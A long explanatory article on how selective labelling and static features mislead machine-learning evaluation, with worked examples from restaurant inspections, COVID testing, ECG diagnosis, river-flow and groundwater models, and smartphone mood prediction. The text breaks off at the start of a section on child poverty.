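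Suppose 10 of 100 small restaurants have vermin. The city inspects 80% of those with vermin and 10% of those without, so it visits 8 of the 10 and 9 of the other 90. Vermin is then present in 8 of the 17 inspected restaurants (47%) but only 2 of the 83 uninspected ones (2.4%). The formulas give the same result, with odds of $\frac{1}{9} \times 8 \approx 0.89$ for inspected restaurants and $\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 0.025$ for uninspected ones.

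Now suppose the city inspects 90% of large restaurants whether or not anyone phones. For them $a$ equals $b$, and the rate of vermin is 10% in both groups. Suppose also that among restaurants without vermin, 5% of small ones and 30% of large ones fail for other reasons. The total failure rates are then:

| | Inspected | Not inspected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small restaurants | 50% | 7% | 14.5% |
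| Large restaurants | 37% | 37% | 37% |

A model fitted to the inspected restaurants ranks small ones as riskier than large ones, which is correct for those restaurants but backwards for the rest. The model hasn't overfitted, and more labels from the same inspection rule would only reduce the statistical uncertainty in the wrong ranking. Floor area doesn't affect vermin in this example. It predicts vermin among inspected restaurants only because inspectors seldom visit a small restaurant without a tip-off.

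The ranking reverses when the two kinds of restaurant differ more in the hidden problem than in the visible one. Here, among inspected restaurants, the rates of vermin differ by 37 percentage points (47% against 10%), while the rates of other failures differ by 25 points in the opposite direction.

Selection of this kind also affects next year's predictions for restaurants that already have a label. If vermin comes and goes, the city recorded many of its labels for small restaurants when the problem was worse than usual. A model that uses static features to identify a restaurant and return its old label will then overstate the risk, even if the restaurant's usual condition has not changed.

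### Age, occupation and smoking as misleading signals

Epidemiologists call this mechanism collider bias. According to *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, restricting an analysis to people who were tested can create, inflate or reverse an association.

Date of birth never changes, and it strongly affects who has a mammogram. In Britain, women are invited for breast screening from the age of 50. Balachandar and colleagues analysed 54,746 women who were 45 or under at the start of a ten-year period. About half of them had a mammogram. One version of the model learned a trend in which cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts earlier medical research. The same false trend appeared among the tested women, because women who have a mammogram before the screening age often have a particular reason to. When the researchers set the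 overall rate of breast cancer in the model to about 2% of all the women, it learned a more plausible trend.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health-care workers were tested often because of their exposure, while many other people were tested only when they were ill enough to go to hospital. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes how working in health care therefore seemed to protect against severe disease in the testing data.

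Smoking is a less certain case. In *Risk factors for SARS-CoV-2 among patients*, a study of English general practices, smokers were less likely than non-smokers to test positive among tested patients. One possible explanation given in the study is that smokers cough more, so they get tested more often even when they aren't infected. This would raise $b$ for smokers in the odds formula and so lower the infection rate among those tested. Another explanation it gives is that smoking affects how well the test detects the virus.

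*The association between maternal characteristics and SARS-CoV-2 in pregnancy* (Örtqvist, Magnus and colleagues, 2022) uses Swedish records to compare two testing policies. Where women were tested mainly because of symptoms, smokers had 0.46 times the odds of a recorded infection compared with non-smokers. Where hospitals tested every woman they admitted, the ratio was 1.06. For gestational diabetes, the ratio was 1.67 under the first policy and 0.81 under the second. But the records contained no negative results, so the comparison group in both analyses included women who were never tested. The 0.46 could therefore mean that infected smokers were less likely to get tested, which is a different error from the one in the English data. It is also based on only 24 smokers with a positive test. Not every association depended on the policy, as women born in the Middle East or Africa had higher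 odds than women born in Scandinavia under both, with ratios of 1.79 and 1.68.

### Heart recordings from tested and untested patients

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer looked for the reversal in heart patients. When doctors suspect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in the blood supply to the heart muscle, they record the heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG). They confirm the diagnosis by threading a tube into the heart's arteries (catheterisation), but only in patients they consider likely to need it. Some forms of the syndrome change the ECG in recognisable ways, but others, especially unstable angina, can leave it looking normal. Doctors then have to rely on symptoms and other tests, which an ECG model is not given.

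In an initial simulation, an ECG signal $x$ runs from 0 to 1. The chance of visible disease rises with $x$ from 5% to 35%, while the chance of hidden disease does not depend on $x$. Doctors also see a warning sign that the ECG doesn't show, in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of those without it. They test 90% of patients who have the sign. For patients without the sign, the chance of a test rises with $x$ from 5% to 90%.

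Hidden disease made up 70% of all cases in the first experiment. When doctors tested at random, the score learned from tested patients ranked untested patients somewhat better than chance. As testing shifted from random to targeted, the AUROC fell below 0.5 about 60% of the way through and ended at 0.38. In a second experiment, with fully targeted testing, the ranking reversed once hidden disease exceeded roughly 35% to 40% of cases. The scores came from the exact probabilities, not a fitted model, so overfitting can't explain the reversal.

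The real data came from two groups of patients. All 18,909 patients in the first group, from Chongqing, China, had their coronary arteries examined, so their records show which form of the disease they had, if any. The second group, from the emergency department of an American teaching hospital, included 2,157 patients who had a catheterisation within 10 days and 42,671 who had neither that nor a stress test.

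The researchers started with three ECG foundation models, large networks already trained on many recordings. They trained them further on the catheterised American patients to predict whether a patient had a stent or bypass operation within 10 days. Among catheterised patients, the models reached AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Nobody knows which untested patients would have needed an operation, so for them the researchers used a substitute outcome, a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The AUROCs for untested patients were 0.381 to 0.478, meaning that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. For deaths alone, they were 0.387 to 0.442.

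Schubert and colleagues then trained separate models on the Chongqing patients, one for each form of the disease, and applied them to the untested American patients:

| Target in training | AUROC for that target, Chongqing | AUROC for 30-day events, untested American patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a typical ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack with a blocked artery (OMI) | 0.866 | 0.709 |
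| Heart attack without the typical pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |

Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest scores for unstable angina had events, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores. For blocked arteries, the rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 30.5% in the highest. Unstable angina made up 70% of the positive cases used to train the model for any acute coronary syndrome. That model's event rates were highest at both ends of the score range, which fits a mixture of a real signal and a false one.

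Schubert and colleagues conclude that the choice of outcome to predict matters under selective labels. A medically valid outcome can be a poor target if it includes cases that can't be detected from the inputs. In their simulation, a score for visible disease alone still ranked untested patients better than chance, though it understates total risk because it omits hidden cases. Restricting the target this way requires labels that record why each case was positive. The city could do this by training on the kinds of violation that its features can plausibly predict, if inspectors record the kind.

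The study can't show that selection caused all of the reversal. A cardiovascular event is only a proxy for a missed acute coronary syndrome, since many missed cases never lead to an event and events also happen for other reasons. The drop from above 0.740 to below 0.480 also combines a change of patients with a change of outcome. The Chongqing models can be compared on the same outcome, and the unstable angina model already scored 0.402 for 30-day events among catheterised patients, so it ranked patients in the wrong direction even before it was applied to untested ones. This may be partly because its negative training examples included all the heart attack patients, about 23% of the total. It could therefore learn that an alarming ECG means "not unstable angina" even without selective testing. This objection doesn't apply to the three models trained on operations.

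The study measures the effect of selection but provides little evidence about static features. An ECG changes from one recording to the next, and the Chongqing tests used only patients who were not in the training data, so a classifier could not have scored higher on those tests by recognising patients.

### Selection of units whose status is stable

Labels can also come mostly from units that haven't changed. Suppose the city inspected all 1,000 restaurants last year, and 200 of them have changed status since. New owners caused most of the changes, and this year the city gives new owners a few months before their first inspection. As a result, it has labels for 380 of the 800 stable restaurants but only 20 of the 200 that changed.

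Only 5% of the labelled restaurants changed status, compared with 30% of the 600 unlabelled ones. The persistence baseline is therefore right for 95% of the labelled restaurants and 70% of the unlabelled ones. Anyone who saw only the 95% figure would think a classifier could barely improve on the baseline.

The selection also makes it harder to learn what the dynamic covariates mean. A random sample of 400 would have contained about 80 changes, and this one has 20. Even a model that learns the effect of complaints correctly will underestimate the risk of a change. The odds formula applies again, with "changed status" in place of "has vermin". If selection depends only on whether the status changed, the odds of a change among labelled restaurants are the true odds multiplied by

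$$\frac{20/200}{380/800} \approx 0.21$$

If a restaurant's rising complaints give it a 50% chance of changing, its odds of changing are 1. The model will estimate the odds at 0.21, or a 17% chance, and predict no change.

Restricting a dataset to clear-cut cases, such as the very bad and spotless inspections in the Yelp study, is a related kind of selection. It leaves out borderline restaurants, which may be the most likely to change from one inspection to the next.

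### When the model decides which labels come next

When an organisation acts on a model's predictions, those predictions affect the data the model is later trained on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender that accepts applicants whose score reaches a threshold, observes repayment only for them, and retrains the model on those outcomes.

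They prove that a single round of retraining can move the model as far as possible from the one that training on every label would produce. In their example, 10% of applicants have $x=1$, 90% have $x=-1$, and all of them would repay. The model's score is $\theta x$, with $\theta$ between 0 and an upper limit $B$. If the lender could see every outcome, the best choice would be $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. But with any positive $\theta$, the lender accepts only applicants with $x=1$. They all repay, so a higher $\theta$ always fits the visible data better, and retraining pushes it up to $B$. If $B$ is large, the model then wrongly gives the other 90% of applicants almost no chance of repaying.

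The example is contrived, since the model has no constant term and $\theta$ can't be negative, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending, each with 100,000 applicants, in which the lender's decisions affected people's later credit scores. Their method assumes something close to the worst about rejected applicants, within set limits, and it produced a model closer to the full-information solution than training only on accepted applicants did. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants. The limits in their method depend on how quickly repayment changes with the features, which can't be learned from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

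Static covariates can make this feedback worse. If the city's risk scores depend mostly on district, cuisine and building, the ranking hardly changes from year to year. If the city inspects the 400 highest-ranked restaurants each year, it will keep visiting the same 400 and may never get a label to correct its estimates for the other 600.

A decision can also change the outcome that the label records. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, it is unknown whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or because another complication, such as organ failure, came first. If the training data count all these patients as "did not recover", a model largely learns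 when doctors stopped treatment. Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models that scored about equally well on patients with known outcomes gave quite different probabilities for the others. No later observation can show which model was right about them, and if a low score leads a doctor to withdraw treatment, the patient's death will seem to confirm the score.

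## Do models learn what a place is like, or only which place it is?

A model that has learned what places are like may score no better on places in its training data than a model that only recognises them. Testing both on places that supplied no training data tells them apart. Environmental scientists have often done this, because they tend to have long records from a few hundred places and need predictions for the places in between. They mostly predict numbers, such as temperature or river flow, rather than categories, but a model can memorise a place in either case.

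### Air temperature in Antarctica and soil moisture on a farm

An early demonstration came from Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection*. They used random forests to predict air temperature in Antarctica and the water content of the soil at the R.J. Cook Agronomy Farm in the United States. They scored the models with ordinary cross-validation and again with grouped validation, holding out whole locations. Then they removed variables that seemed to mislead the models and repeated the second test. The scores are $R^2$ values:

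| | Records split at random | Whole locations held out | Whole locations held out, fewer variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic air temperature | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Soil moisture on the farm | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Both models looked excellent on the random split. At a new location in Antarctica, however, the model's squared error was only 24% lower than that from always guessing the average.

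The drop from 0.90 to 0.24 doesn't by itself prove that the model memorised locations, because any model has more trouble predicting at new locations, where it has no past measurements. The last column is better evidence. If the removed variables had been useless at new locations, dropping them would have left the score about the same. In Antarctica the score nearly doubled, so the model must have been using those variables in a way that gave wrong answers elsewhere. Meyer and colleagues warn in particular that variables that stay constant over time can cause this kind of overfitting.

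Removing variables closed about a third of the gap in Antarctica and about a seventh of it on the farm. The rest may be due to the difficulty of predicting at new locations, or to remaining overfitting. The improved scores may also be slightly too high, because the procedure chose the variables by their performance on held-out locations.

### The Nash–Sutcliffe score

Hydrologists have been working on the same question since at least 2019. They usually grade their river networks with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is $R^2$ computed separately for each river:

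$$\text{NSE}_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_{it}-\hat{y}_{it})^2}{\sum_t (y_{it}-\bar{y}_i)^2}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the flow of river $i$ on day $t$ and $\bar{y}_i$ is that river's average flow. Studies of many rivers usually report the median score.

The formula compares each river with its own average, so a model that predicted only each river's usual level would score about 0. In Reich's example, by contrast, predicting each person's usual level was enough for an $R^2$ of 0.84.

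Getting the level wrong still costs a lot. If a model reproduces every rise and fall of a river but is always too high by an amount $b$, its score is

$$1 - \frac{b^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the river's flow. An error of half a standard deviation brings the score down to 0.75, and an error of one standard deviation brings it down to 0. A network that recognises a river can draw on its stored level and response to rain. For an unfamiliar river, it has to infer both from the weather and the static features.

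### What attributes add for familiar rivers

Hydrologists call the static facts about a catchment its attributes. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* measured how much they help, using 531 American catchments and 27 attributes that describe climate, vegetation, soil and terrain. The researchers trained networks on the years 1999 to 2008 and tested them on the same catchments in the years 1989 to 1999. The attributes helped most where the network had been failing badly. Adding them raised the median NSE from 0.59 to 0.73 and the mean from 0.39 to 0.69, and reduced the number of catchments where the network did no better than a constant guess from 28 to 2.

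As the researchers concluded, the attributes contain information that helps to distinguish how different catchments respond to rain. But a serial number would also distinguish the catchments, and the learned site codes of Shalev and colleagues raised the median just as much. The mean was also the same with codes as with attributes, and predictions for only one catchment were no better than a constant guess. Their explanation is that nine years of daily records were enough for the network to learn the relevant properties of each site. They expected codes to beat attributes if the records were long enough, because attributes contain measurement errors and omit relevant properties.

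Unlike random numbers, a code that the network learns could still encode something physical, such as how much water the soil holds. In *Regionalization in a global hydrologic deep learning model*, Li, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) replaced each catchment's physical description with a list of random values and found that the network still performed robustly on catchments with flow records.

So a good score on familiar rivers is no evidence that a network uses what its attributes mean.

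### Random numbers for 108 wells

Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, ran the random-number test on both familiar and unfamiliar sites. They predicted the weekly groundwater level in 108 German wells from the weather of the previous year. Five versions of the network differed only in their static features:

- 18 facts about the well's surroundings, covering geology, soil, terrain, land cover and climate
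- 9 statistics that summarise the well's own past levels, such as how strongly they follow the seasons
- 18 random integers between 0 and 9
- 9 random integers between 0 and 9
- no static features

The researchers tested predictions for familiar wells on the years 2012 to 2015, which came after the training data. To test predictions for unfamiliar wells, they divided the wells into ten groups and predicted each group with a network trained on the other nine. They ran every version ten times with different random starting weights.

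The published scores for unfamiliar wells were wrong. *Corrigendum to “On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models”* (2025) reports that one line of code had attached static features to the wrong wells in those runs. The table gives the average NSE before and after the correction, which did not change the scores for familiar wells.

| Static features | Familiar wells | Unfamiliar wells, first published | Unfamiliar wells, corrected |
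|---|---|---|---|
| 18 facts about the surroundings | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 18 random integers | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 9 random integers | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 9 statistics of past levels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

On familiar wells, 18 random integers did as well as 18 real facts (0.8215 against 0.8213), and both did much better than using no static features. The random integers contain no information about which wells resemble each other, so they can only have helped the network recognise individual wells.

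On unfamiliar wells, predictions were worse with random integers than with no static features. Scores fell by 0.05 with 18 integers and by 0.07 with 9. The network had learned to adjust its predictions to each well's integers, so a new well's integers triggered an adjustment unrelated to that well. Real facts about the surroundings gave slightly better predictions than random integers, but slightly worse ones than no static features. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With real facts, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the ten runs were 0.64 and 0.76, and with 18 random integers they were 0.61 and 0.74.

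The correction matters more than the researchers suggest. They first concluded that the network used static features only as "unique identifiers", partly because it did about equally badly on unfamiliar wells whichever kind of static feature it was given. But the coding error had in effect shuffled the real features among the wells, which made them little better than random numbers. With the error fixed, the network scored 0.80 on unfamiliar wells when given statistics of past levels, almost as high as on familiar wells. It had therefore learned how a well's behaviour depends on those statistics and could apply this to wells it had never seen.

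Heudorfer and colleagues maintain that their overall conclusions stand, because they were mainly interested in the facts about the surroundings, which still didn't help. They also point out that nobody can compute statistics of past levels for a place without a well, which is where predictions for new locations would be most useful. Both points are fair, but the corrected result shows that static features can do more than identify a place. Whether they do depends on how well they describe the behaviour that the network has to predict.

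Recognising a well helped a model only if the well was unusual. On one well that Heudorfer and colleagues show in detail, every version with static features scored above 0.8 when the well was familiar, while the version without them scored 0.17. When the same well was unfamiliar, all the versions made similar predictions. Another well responded to the weather in a typical way, and every version scored above 0.8 on it whether or not it was familiar.

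Testing on unfamiliar wells was also easier in one respect than predicting for a place with no well. The researchers rescaled each well's record to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the network only had to predict how the water rose and fell around its usual level, not how high it stood.

### Rivers without flow records

Hydrologists call a river "ungauged" if nobody measures its flow. In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues simulated this situation by dividing the 531 catchments into groups and predicting the flow in each group with a network trained without data from that group. The median NSE was 0.69, according to the abstract on Upstream Tech's website (2019). SAC-SMA, a conventional model, scored 0.64, even though it had been tuned to each catchment with 15 years of its own flow data. The National Water Model scored 0.58.

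The researchers inferred that the attributes usually contain enough information about how catchments differ to support predictions for new ones. This is the best evidence that models learn what a place is like, because an identifier is useless for a catchment that wasn't in the training data. But the network also received weather data, so comparing it with conventional models can't show how much of the 0.69 came from the attributes. That would require a comparison with the same network without the attributes.

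Heudorfer and colleagues made this comparison in their 2025 study of the same 531 catchments. The study also corrected two weaknesses of the groundwater work, which had few sites and used a network that processed static and dynamic features separately before combining them. All the river networks received 15 daily weather series, five variables from each of three datasets. One version also received the usual 27 attributes, a second received the mean and standard deviation of each weather series as 30 static features, and a third received no static features.

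The researchers trained each version on all 531 catchments and tested it on other years, then repeated this while leaving out a fifth of the catchments at a time. On catchments seen in training, the version with attributes matched the best published model, which has a median NSE of 0.797 by their calculation. On catchments left out of training, the three versions scored between 0.639 and 0.690. In both tests, the version with attributes did best, the one with weather statistics came close behind, and the one with no static features did worst.

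The version without static features scored roughly the same on familiar and unfamiliar catchments. If that score was about 0.64 in both tests, adding static features raised it by about 0.16 on familiar catchments and 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, a gain about two-thirds smaller. This difference is one reason Heudorfer and colleagues think the features probably act as identifiers on familiar catchments.

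This loss differs from the harm that Meyer and colleagues found in Antarctica, where some variables made predictions for new locations worse. In the river study, the attributes still improved such predictions on average, although a substantial number of individual catchments did moderately better without them, in no clear regional pattern. For a familiar catchment, the network has nine years of flow data, which reflect everything about the catchment, including things that no attribute describes. Even a network that used the attributes perfectly would do worse on a new river if, for example, they omitted cracks in the rock that drain water away.

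The near-tie between attributes and weather statistics can also mislead. On familiar catchments, the network could be using either set of inputs as an identifier, since 30 statistics can single out a catchment as easily as 27 attributes can. An identifier is no help on unfamiliar catchments, so the tie there needs another explanation. Nine of the 27 attributes describe climate, and Heudorfer and colleagues found that the terrain and vegetation attributes also overlap with the weather statistics. A network that relies on weather statistics may well have learned what a place's climate is like. The near-tie suggests that information about soil, rock and vegetation added little more.

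Heudorfer and colleagues suggest two reasons the attributes didn't help more. The data may be too few or too unrepresentative for the network to learn how attributes affect flow, or the usual network designs may be unable to extract the information in the attributes. They still recommend keeping the full set because it gave the best predictions on both familiar and unfamiliar catchments, and they call the scores on unfamiliar catchments "remarkably high". They also argue that redundant inputs generally don't hurt a neural network. This is worth checking each time, because in the groundwater study the facts about the surroundings didn't help on unfamiliar wells and may have done slight harm.

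The "ungauged" catchments in these tests all have gauges, because the predictions could not be scored without them. Gauged catchments are a selected group, and these 531 are more selected than most because the dataset's compilers chose catchments with relatively little human interference and a later selection kept only those smaller than 2,000 square kilometres. A catchment whose river runs through a city or has several dams could behave differently from all of them. The tests measure how much a network depends on recognising catchments, but not the additional error from learning only from gauged ones.

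### Better descriptions of a catchment

If the attributes are the weak point, a better description should improve predictions for unfamiliar catchments. In April 2026 Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues, in *Better data or better architecture?*, tried several on the same 531 catchments, again leaving out a fifth at a time:

| Static features | Median NSE, unfamiliar catchments |
|---|---|
| None | 0.634 |
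| Coordinates | 0.664 |
| Satellite measurements of reflected light | 0.668 |
| Weather statistics | 0.673 |
| Elevation and area | 0.678 |
| The usual 27 attributes | 0.696 |
| AlphaEarth | 0.705 |
| AlphaEarth, elevation and area, weather statistics and coordinates | 0.718 |

AlphaEarth is a dataset that describes each place on Earth with 64 numbers, compressed from satellite images and other information. The numbers have no individual meaning, and together they are more than enough to identify every catchment. Yet they improved predictions for catchments the network had never seen. So a network can learn something that applies elsewhere from a description detailed enough to identify a place.

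Latitude and longitude don't directly measure soil or rainfall, but they provided about half the benefit of the 27 attributes. A new catchment often has neighbours in the training data, and the network can presumably predict that it will behave like them. This is a legitimate way to fill gaps in a map, but it would probably fail for a catchment far from any in the training data.

The researchers also tried two more elaborate network designs. The best combination of data and design reached 0.721, compared with 0.696 for the ordinary network with the usual attributes. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Most of it came from the data and very little from the design. The best set of features included no soil or geology maps, which supply 10 of the usual 27 attributes. Experts draw such maps partly by judgement, so the researchers left them out and would like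 to see soil and rock datasets based purely on measurements.

Random numbers work as static features only for catchments in the training data. For those catchments, the weather and flow records together already contain what a network needs to learn about how each one responds to rain. The static features then only have to identify the catchment, and any unique set of numbers can do that. Where there are no flow records, the static features have to supply the missing information, so they need to describe what the catchment is like.

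Other studies from 2026 also found that descriptions matter, but their scores are hard to compare. *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* (2026) trained networks on catchments similar to the one being predicted. Heudorfer and colleagues quote its scores as 0.612 with AlphaEarth and 0.553 with the usual attributes. Both are lower than the 0.634 that their own network achieved without static features.

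In *Basin2Vec*, Talha, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to describe catchments from maps and weather records, without flow data. On 671 familiar catchments, a standard prediction network had a median NSE of 0.782 with these descriptions and 0.747 with the usual attributes. On unfamiliar catchments, it scored 0.460 with the descriptions and 0.071 with the attributes. Both scores are well below the roughly 0.69 that other researchers have obtained on unfamiliar catchments with the same attributes. Talha and colleagues used more catchments, different test years and only one weather dataset, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain a score of 0.071, so their baseline may have failed for some other reason. The study is therefore weak evidence that the new descriptions transfer better.

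*EvoBench* (2026) suggests that the design of the network can matter after all. It compared several designs on monitored and unmonitored catchments. The standard network was the best on monitored catchments, but its NSE was 0.191 lower on unmonitored ones. The design that uses static features only to set its input gate dropped by 0.105 and had the highest NSE of the networks on unmonitored catchments, at 0.529. A plausible reason is that a network can memorise less about each catchment if static features can affect it in only one way. *EvoBench* didn't test this directly, and part of the smaller drop reflects the design's lower score on monitored catchments.

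In these follow-ups, static features can raise the score on unfamiliar catchments from 0.634 to 0.721, roughly half of what the usual attributes add on familiar ones. The networks therefore learn something about what catchments are like. But the best score for an unfamiliar catchment is still well below the score of about 0.80 that the same kind of network reaches on a familiar one, and no description of a catchment has yet made up for missing flow records.

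### Cutting down half the forest

A network that has learned how forest affects a river should be able to predict what happens if the forest disappears. Heudorfer and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study by changing the attributes of 63 catchments while keeping the weather the same. They halved the share of land under forest and cut two measures of vegetation density by 18%. They used the networks built for unfamiliar catchments, without retraining them, so none could return a response it had stored for the catchment being tested.

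Trees take up water and release it into the air, so a river normally carries more water after people clear the forest around it. The researchers had picked the 63 catchments because an increase was especially likely there. A large review of field experiments had found no cases of a decrease.

On average, the predicted flow rose by 6.9%, a statistically significant change in the right direction, but it fell in 43% of the catchments. The researchers had trained the network five times from different random starting points, and the increase was significant in only two of those runs. They concluded that the network has some ability to generalise from attributes, but that this ability is limited and not robust. They would also have expected such a drastic loss of forest to change a river's behaviour much more fundamentally.

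The network moved its prediction in the wrong direction in 27 of the 63 catchments (43%), which is little better than guessing. A network that had learned nothing about forests and moved each prediction up or down at random would be wrong in about half of the catchments, and in roughly one case out of six it would be wrong in 27 or fewer. The average change was positive because the increases outweighed the decreases.

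One possible explanation is that the network uses the 27 attributes largely to identify the catchment. Changing three of them would then produce a combination that belongs to no catchment, or one that happens to resemble another catchment's, so the prediction could move in either direction.

The network could also have learned something true about forested places and still have given the wrong answer. Forests tend to grow where rain is plentiful, and rivers there usually carry a lot of water. Rainfall is one of the network's inputs, but the network may not fully separate its effect from that of forest, and the training data include no catchment both before and after clearing. The network could therefore associate less forest with less water, which would be a fair description of how catchments differ but a wrong prediction of what happens when one of them is cleared.

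## Do models that predict current levels well also predict change?

Heudorfer and colleagues had to use a hypothetical loss of forest to test how their networks would respond. Other researchers have tested models on real changes, using records of people, villages, fields and countries from more than one date. Most of these models predict numbers, such as a stress rating or a count of deaths. The studies provide more evidence about status-quo prediction than about selective labels, although some cover only a selected group of units.

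A good score for levels promises little about change, and the reason need not be memorisation. Suppose a model estimates the wealth of many villages in two different years, with the same $R^2$ both times. Let $r$ be the correlation between the villages' true wealth in the two years, and $c$ the correlation between the model's errors in the two years. If the average and the spread of wealth stay the same and the errors average zero, the $R^2$ for the change in each village is

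$$R^2_{\text{change}} = 1 - \frac{(1-R^2)(1-c)}{1-r}$$

If the $R^2$ for levels is 0.80, the errors are unrelated and $r = 0.80$, the $R^2$ for change is 0, which is no better than predicting that no village changes. If the villages are more stable, with $r = 0.90$, it falls to −1 because the true changes are small compared with the errors. A model that gives each village the same prediction in both years also scores 0. A low score for change can therefore come from either status-quo prediction or ordinary noise.

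### Stress and happiness from phone locations

DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, examined attempts to infer mood from smartphone data. They used two public datasets from American universities, in which participants' phones recorded their location and the participants rated their own stress or happiness. After the researchers dropped people with too few records, 15 students remained in one dataset and 31 people in the other. They computed features from each day's locations, such as the share of the day spent at home and how routine the day was, and fitted standard models to predict that day's rating.

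They compared the models with two rules that ignore the phone data. The population baseline always predicts the most common answer among all participants, or the average if the outcome is a number. The personal baseline always predicts each person's own most common or average answer. The improvement over the personal baseline is what they call "user lift":

$$\text{user lift}_i = \text{error of the personal baseline}_i - \text{error of the model}_i$$

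A positive value means that the model did better for person $i$ than assuming the day was ordinary. DeMasi and colleagues recommend calculating this lift for every participant and testing whether the average is above zero. They used a permutation test, which typically flips the signs of randomly chosen people's lifts, repeats this many times, and counts how often the new average is at least as large as the real one.

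Models fitted to one person at a time had much lower errors than the population baseline. They did not do significantly better than the personal baseline on any of the six tasks:

| Task | Personal baseline error | Model error | Average user lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed or not, students | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | 0.481 |
| Happy or not, second dataset | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | 0.967 |
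| Stressed or not, second dataset | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | 0.240 |
| Stress level, students | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.988 |
| Happiness level, second dataset | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
| Stress level, second dataset | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

The first three rows give the percentage of wrong predictions, and the last three give the root mean squared error in points on the rating scale. For the students' stress, the phone data prevented about one wrong prediction per 1,000 days.

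The comparison slightly favoured the baseline, because DeMasi and colleagues included the day being predicted in each person's average but left it out when fitting the model. For someone with 30 days of data, predicting the average of the other 29 gives an error about 3% higher than the baseline's. That is roughly the gap in the last three rows, so those models probably learned little beyond each person's average. With so few participants, the test could also have missed a modest benefit, and the lift of 1.82 points may be real.

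Each model was fitted to a single person, so its constant term could store that person's usual mood without any static covariates. The study therefore measures how well a model can appear to perform by predicting only the usual level, not the use of static covariates as identifiers. According to DeMasi and colleagues, guessing each person's average can explain over 80% of the variance in some mood measures. That is about as much as in Reich's simulation.

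They also reviewed earlier studies that predicted mood or stress from sensors, and found that about 77% did not compare their models with a personal baseline. They describe these studies as using the population baseline, but by their own count only about half of all the studies reported it. Where errors were available for both the model and the personal baseline, the model usually did only slightly better and sometimes did worse.

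### Mood studies since 2017

Some later researchers have adopted the stricter comparison. *Mixed Effects Random Forests for Personalised Predictions of Clinical Depression Severity* (2023) uses user lift and the permutation test, and adds the worst error for any single participant. Others still leave it out. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (2026) points to two earlier studies that did not use a personal average as a benchmark, so it is unclear how much their phone data added.

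*TrustmeWatcher* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It describes an application that predicts employees' well-being, on a scale from 0 to 6, from their activity. The researchers trained the model on each person's earlier days and tested it on later ones. Predicting the average of all participants gave a mean squared error of 1.3, predicting each person's own average gave 0.85, and the model gave 0.78. The model's error was 40% below the population baseline but only 8% below the personal one.

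Sensors seem to help with some people and outcomes but not others. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a year-long study from 2026, the models significantly beat a personal baseline for about three-quarters of participants. Some improvements were very small, and the researchers warn against equating them with clinical usefulness. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, also from 2026, phone data improved on the personal average for negative feelings but not significantly for positive ones. *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context* reports an average $R^2$ of just 0.06, and its models did worse than a baseline for some participants.

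A person's recent answers can be a harder baseline to beat than their average answer. *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset of phone and wearable recordings, compares models on the last fifth of each person's answers. Predictions from the same person's earlier answers were significantly better than those from current sensor data in every comparison but one. The exception was predicting arousal from only the most recent answer. Adding sensor data from earlier moments to a network's input did not improve its predictions.

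The researchers classed each answer as high or low relative to that person's own median in the training period. This removes most of the differences between people's usual levels, so those differences can't explain much of the advantage. It more likely arises because moods last from one answer to the next, or because people's usual mood had shifted since the training period. Either way, a system that depends on recent answers has to keep collecting them.

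### Child poverty across places and across time

Household surveys are expensive, so researchers train models to estimate poverty from satellite images. Many features in these images, such as hills, rivers and town layouts, hardly change in a decade. A model can use them to identify the area and estimate how poor it used to be.

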